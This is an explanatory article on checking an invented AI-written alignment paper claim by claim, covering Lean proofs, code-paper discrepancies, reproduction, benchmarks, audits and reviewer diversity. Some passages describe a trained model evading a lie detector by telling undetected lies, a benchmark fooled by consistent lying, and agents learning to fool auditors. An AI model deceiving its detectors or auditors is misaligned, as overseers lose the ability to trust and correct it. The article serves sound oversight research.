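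## How would one AI-written alignment paper be checked, claim by claim?

In an invented example, an automated alignment researcher writes a paper about training a model with a lie detector, a second network that flags answers it classifies as deceptive. Training penalizes the model for flagged answers and stops once the detector flags at most 10% of its answers. The researcher proves in Lean that if the detector catches at least 80% of deceptive answers, at most 12.5% of the trained model's answers are deceptive. It also reports an experiment in which the share of deceptive answers fell from 30% in the original model to 12% in the trained one, with 200 test items for each. It concludes that the trained model is safe to deploy.

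A reviewer could give this paper a single score, but it makes at least seven claims, and they need different checks.

| Claim | Check | Who or what performs it | What people must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The proof is valid | Run it through several kernels | A computer | The kernels |
| 2. The formal statement matches the text | Compare the Lean definitions with the text | A person, with help from AI | That person's understanding of both |
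| 3. The assumption holds for the real model | Test the detector on known lies | Agents run the test and people judge it | Unknown lies resemble the known ones |
| 4. The code does what the paper says | Compare the two in detail | An AI, with a person confirming its complaints | The AI missed nothing important |
| 5. The number reproduces | Run the code again | An agent on an isolated computer | The data and the scoring program |
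| 6. The benchmark measures deception | Try it on models known to deceive | Agents run the test and people judge it | The test situations resemble the ones that matter |
| 7. The conclusion follows | Assume the rest is true and ask what it implies | People | Their judgment of acceptable risk |

The first three claims are about the theorem and the next three are about the experiment, so one half of the paper can fail the check while the other passes.

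### The theorem

Suppose the model gives N answers, of which D are deceptive and F are flagged. By assumption, the detector flags at least 0.8D deceptive answers, so

0.8D ≤ F ≤ 0.1N, and therefore D ≤ 0.125N.

Lean can check the first claim in moments. If the check follows the procedure for untrusted authors, which includes a trusted statement file and several kernels, this claim is the safest of the seven.

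Someone has to read the Lean statement to check the second claim. A bound on "the model's answers" sounds like it covers what the model will tell its users, but the Lean statement might cover only a fixed list of training questions.

In *MechAlign*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reviewed the Lean statements of 201 results from OpenAI's mathematics papers. In one paper, the main theorem is that a two-dimensional shape with certain properties exists, but the Lean version doesn't require the shape to be two-dimensional. OpenAI had disclosed this in its notes. An AI reviewer with access to the whole project still reported that the statement matched the text, because it had concentrated on details of the proof.

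The gap was hard to see because the theorem's line contains only the name `MainStatement`, whose meaning is spread over other definitions. Shen and colleagues built a tool that collects the definitions a statement depends on. Here it reduced 4,550 declarations to 24, few enough for a person to read. They have not yet tested whether reviewers make fewer mistakes with the tool.

AI systems can also write the same specification in two formal languages, so people can look for places where the two versions disagree. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) reports a modest benefit on programming tasks. When both versions were wrong, they were wrong in the same way about 22% of the time, compared with 25% for two versions in one language. On a second benchmark, the rates were 6% and 10%.

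The third claim is the theorem's weak point. The training rule rewards the model for avoiding flags, which it can do by becoming honest or by telling lies the detector misses. The theorem's upper bound on the share of deceptive answers is 10% divided by the detector's catch rate. If training reduces the catch rate from 80% to 40%, the bound rises from 12.5% to 25%. At a catch rate of 10%, the bound is 100%, so every answer could be deceptive.

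Agents could test the assumption by telling the trained model a fact, giving it a reason to conceal that fact, and counting how many of the resulting lies the detector flags. They would have to use the trained model because the detector may have worked much better on the original model. If the detector catches 85 of 100 lies, the 95% confidence interval is about 78% to 92%, so the test is too small to show that it catches even 80% of lies like these. A larger test would narrow the interval, but it would still include only lies that somebody had thought of provoking.

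### The experiment

Deception fell by 18 percentage points in the invented experiment. The standard error of the fall is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 200) ≈ 4.0 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval is 18 ± 1.96 × 4.0, or roughly 10 to 26 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall. The calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent. If both models answered the same questions, a paired comparison would probably give a narrower interval. The interval also assumes that the program scored the answers as described.

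The code counts an answer as honest whenever the grader can't classify it, and the paper doesn't mention this. If the trained model gave 20 such answers and the original model gave none, as many as 44 of the trained model's 200 answers could be deceptive, instead of 24. The fall in the deception rate would then be 8 percentage points, with an interval from about −1 to 17. That interval includes zero, so the training might have had no effect.

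In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) tested whether AI can find such discrepancies. They collected 92 real ones from complaints on the code-sharing site GitHub and from reports by people who had tried to reproduce papers. They then gave 22 models the papers and the code. The two best models each found 46.7% of the discrepancies.

The models were usually right when they reported a discrepancy, but they missed many. In a closer study of 20 papers, 88% of the discrepancies that GPT-5 reported were real, as were 95% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. But they found only 51% and 41%, respectively, of the 129 known discrepancies. These misses are the more serious problem, because a person can dismiss a false report by checking the code, but a missed discrepancy leaves them falsely reassured.

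Models had the most trouble when the paper left out an important step that was in the code, as in the invented example. These omissions are hard to find because code contains many details that a paper doesn't need to describe. A step missing from the code is easier to look for, since everything the paper describes should be there. Current models would probably do better than those in the study.

AI reviewers do at least look at code that people would skip. One scientist in the study by Kim and colleagues said that no human reviewer would have opened the raw code to find a problem that, if real, would make the paper's core data wrong. Another scientist had not read the code either, but had asked a different AI, which agreed with the first.

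### Does the number reproduce?

Someone could rescore the saved answers, run the saved models again, or repeat the training from scratch. Rescoring should give exactly 12%. Only repeating the training shows whether the rule works reliably or the agent reported one lucky run. You et al. suggest having AI repeat the training with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices.

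A repeat doesn't have to find the same 18-point fall. With 200 new test items per model, chance alone could easily move the result to anywhere from 7 to 29 points.

The materials needed to check a claim are often missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate research. Code was public for 83% of them, but the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run were public for only 38%.

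*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks a paper's claims and leaves the decision about the paper to people. The tool splits the paper into separate claims, looks for evidence in the literature, the derivations, the code and the design of the experiments, and then runs the code if it can. An agent may repair a broken installation but may not change the experiment, and a run counts as evidence only if it uses the same data, measure and model as the claim. The tool labels each claim as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified.

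In a test on 300 papers whose claims human annotators had already judged, FactReview gave the right label 79.2% of the time. Among claims that the annotators considered flawed or questionable, it flagged 76.4% as problems and wrongly labelled 6.8% as supported. OpenAI's Codex, a general-purpose agent with the same instructions, wrongly labelled 15.3% as supported. On AI-generated papers, these error rates were higher, at 8.4% for FactReview and 18.9% for Codex.

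Running code contributed less to this result than the way the tool assigned its verdicts. Only 28 of the papers had code, and only eight of those produced a run that could settle a claim. The others failed for reasons such as missing files or software that wouldn't install. Switching off execution on the 28 papers raised the share of bad claims labelled as supported from 6.5% to 8.0%. The tool uses an ordinary program to assign the final labels by fixed rules. When the team had a language model apply the same rules to the same evidence instead, the error rate on all 300 papers rose from 6.8% to 12.4%.

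But when the code does run, it can reveal problems that no one would see by reading the paper. One paper described a system that generates city scenes from written instructions. FactReview's agent ran it with "university campus" and then with "industrial district", and the program sent the same description to the part that draws the scene both times.

FactReview also helped human reviewers, who found 9.4 known problems per paper in 25 minutes with its report, compared with 5.6 in 96 minutes without it. Only ten people took part, all graduate students. The list of known problems may also favour FactReview, because its own software proposed the claims that annotators then corrected and judged. The tool costs about $3 per paper, or $14 when it completes an experiment, so a developer could afford to run it on every paper, though repeating the training of a large model would cost far more.

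### The benchmark and the conclusion

Suppose the invented benchmark asks each question twice, once neutrally and once with a reason to lie, and counts conflicting answers as deception. A model that tells the same lie both times would score as honest. Neither repeating the experiment nor running a held-out test with the same design would reveal this error.

Researchers could train a model organism to lie consistently and test whether the benchmark detects the lies. If it doesn't, the benchmark has a serious gap. Even if the benchmark detects them, the real model might still lie in a different way.

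For the seventh claim, suppose the first six are true. Deception on this benchmark then fell by about 10 to 26 points, and at most one in eight of the answers covered by the theorem is deceptive. A model that may deceive in one answer out of eight is not obviously safe to deploy, especially when nobody knows what the lies are about. The evidence would justify testing the training rule further, but not deploying the model.

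It makes sense to check the conclusion first, because a person can do so in a few minutes without reading any code or Lean. The other six checks still matter if people want to use the training rule.

AI reviewers may not notice such a leap. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test on 115 papers, each with one planted reasoning error in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system caught 27% of the errors. Its working notes sometimes identified an error that its review omitted. The systems used open models, one of them quite small, so stronger models would probably catch more. Still, the best reviewers caught 70% to 80% of other planted errors, which suggests that the catch rate for one kind of error does not reliably predict the rate for another.

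### How to spend limited human hours

You and colleagues call their approach *verification-first* review. They want AI to produce evidence that people can inspect, such as a map from each claim to its support, instead of imitating human reviews. They describe the shortage of human time with a quantity called verification pressure:

Λ = R × C / B.

Let R be the number of claims that arrive in a given period, C the time needed to settle one, and B the time available for checking, and define Λ = RC/B. If Λ is greater than 1, people can verify only a fraction 1/Λ of the claims. C is adjusted for how decisive the evidence is, so a check that is half as decisive counts as taking twice as long.

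Suppose agents write 100 papers a month with seven claims each, and a person needs three hours to check a claim. Checking every claim would take 2,100 hours. If reviewers have 210 hours, Λ, the ratio of hours needed to hours available, is 10, and they can check a tenth of the claims. You et al. suggest asking authors to name one main claim per paper and attach a plan for verifying it. Checking only the main claims would take 300 hours, so reviewers could cover 70% of them. However, a flaw in one of a paper's other claims could undermine its main one.

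The case for verification-first review comes from an argument and a mathematical model. The closest thing to a trial is FactReview's study of human reviewers, which measured how many problems they found in individual papers, not whether a whole field became more reliable.

Auditors can choose a few papers at random and check every claim in them. If they audit 30 papers out of 1,000 and find no flaws, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of the thousand are flawed, provided they haven't missed any. Auditing the most suspicious papers would probably uncover more flaws but wouldn't give a fair estimate of how common they are.

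You et al. also expect random audits to discourage authors from submitting work that can't survive scrutiny. If an agent gets 1 point for each accepted paper and faces a 3% chance of an audit, the penalty for failing one must be more than 33 points for bad papers to lower its expected score. Audits can deter AI agents only if the results affect their training, but that training could also teach them to fool auditors. A developer could use some audits for training and keep others purely for measurement. You et al. base their proposal on their model and have not tried the audits.

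Planting errors in papers makes it possible to estimate how many genuine ones reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, or 70%, and also find 14 genuine ones, there were probably about 20 genuine errors, of which they missed about six. Litvak considered a similar calculation for each type of error and pointed out that it fails when reviewers never catch a certain type, because nobody can then tell whether the papers contain none of those errors or many.

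One paper can contain several planted errors. Zubeldia and colleagues put four in each copy and found no measurable sign that a blatant error distracted reviewers from a subtle one. But someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before other agents build on them. Researchers have repeatedly tested this method on AI reviewers of ordinary scientific papers. Bowkis and colleagues recommend using it on a whole body of alignment research, but that is still a proposal.

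**Reviewers from different model families.** Several experiments support using a different model to review a paper from the one that wrote it. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, reports that all six models tested were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, even though they weren't told which model had written each answer.

Even models from different families are not fully independent. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. Their results had a correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families, so the 17 together were worth fewer than three independent voters.

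In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 AI-written programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the material caught 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by another company's model caught 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer. A cheap outside model did no better than the original one. The records of the same-model reviews also lack the raw output needed to check them.

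Using different checking methods may matter as much as using different models. In the astrophysics papers that Zubeldia and colleagues used, Skepthical, which reads the cited papers, was best at catching citation errors. Claude Code, which wrote programs to check the numbers, was best at catching numerical errors. For both types, whether one tool caught an error was almost unrelated to whether the other did.

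Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could also condense many papers into a few new studies, so that people have less to read. They call this *compactification* and would score the new studies by how well a second agent can predict the original papers' conclusions from them.

Suppose agents condense 200 papers into five studies, and the second agent uses them to predict 180 of the 200 conclusions correctly. If it could have guessed 170 without reading anything, the studies added little. If developers train agents to raise the score, the studies might become more informative to another AI without becoming clearer to people. Bowkis and colleagues list the idea as future research. A trial could include human experts who make the same predictions from the five studies.
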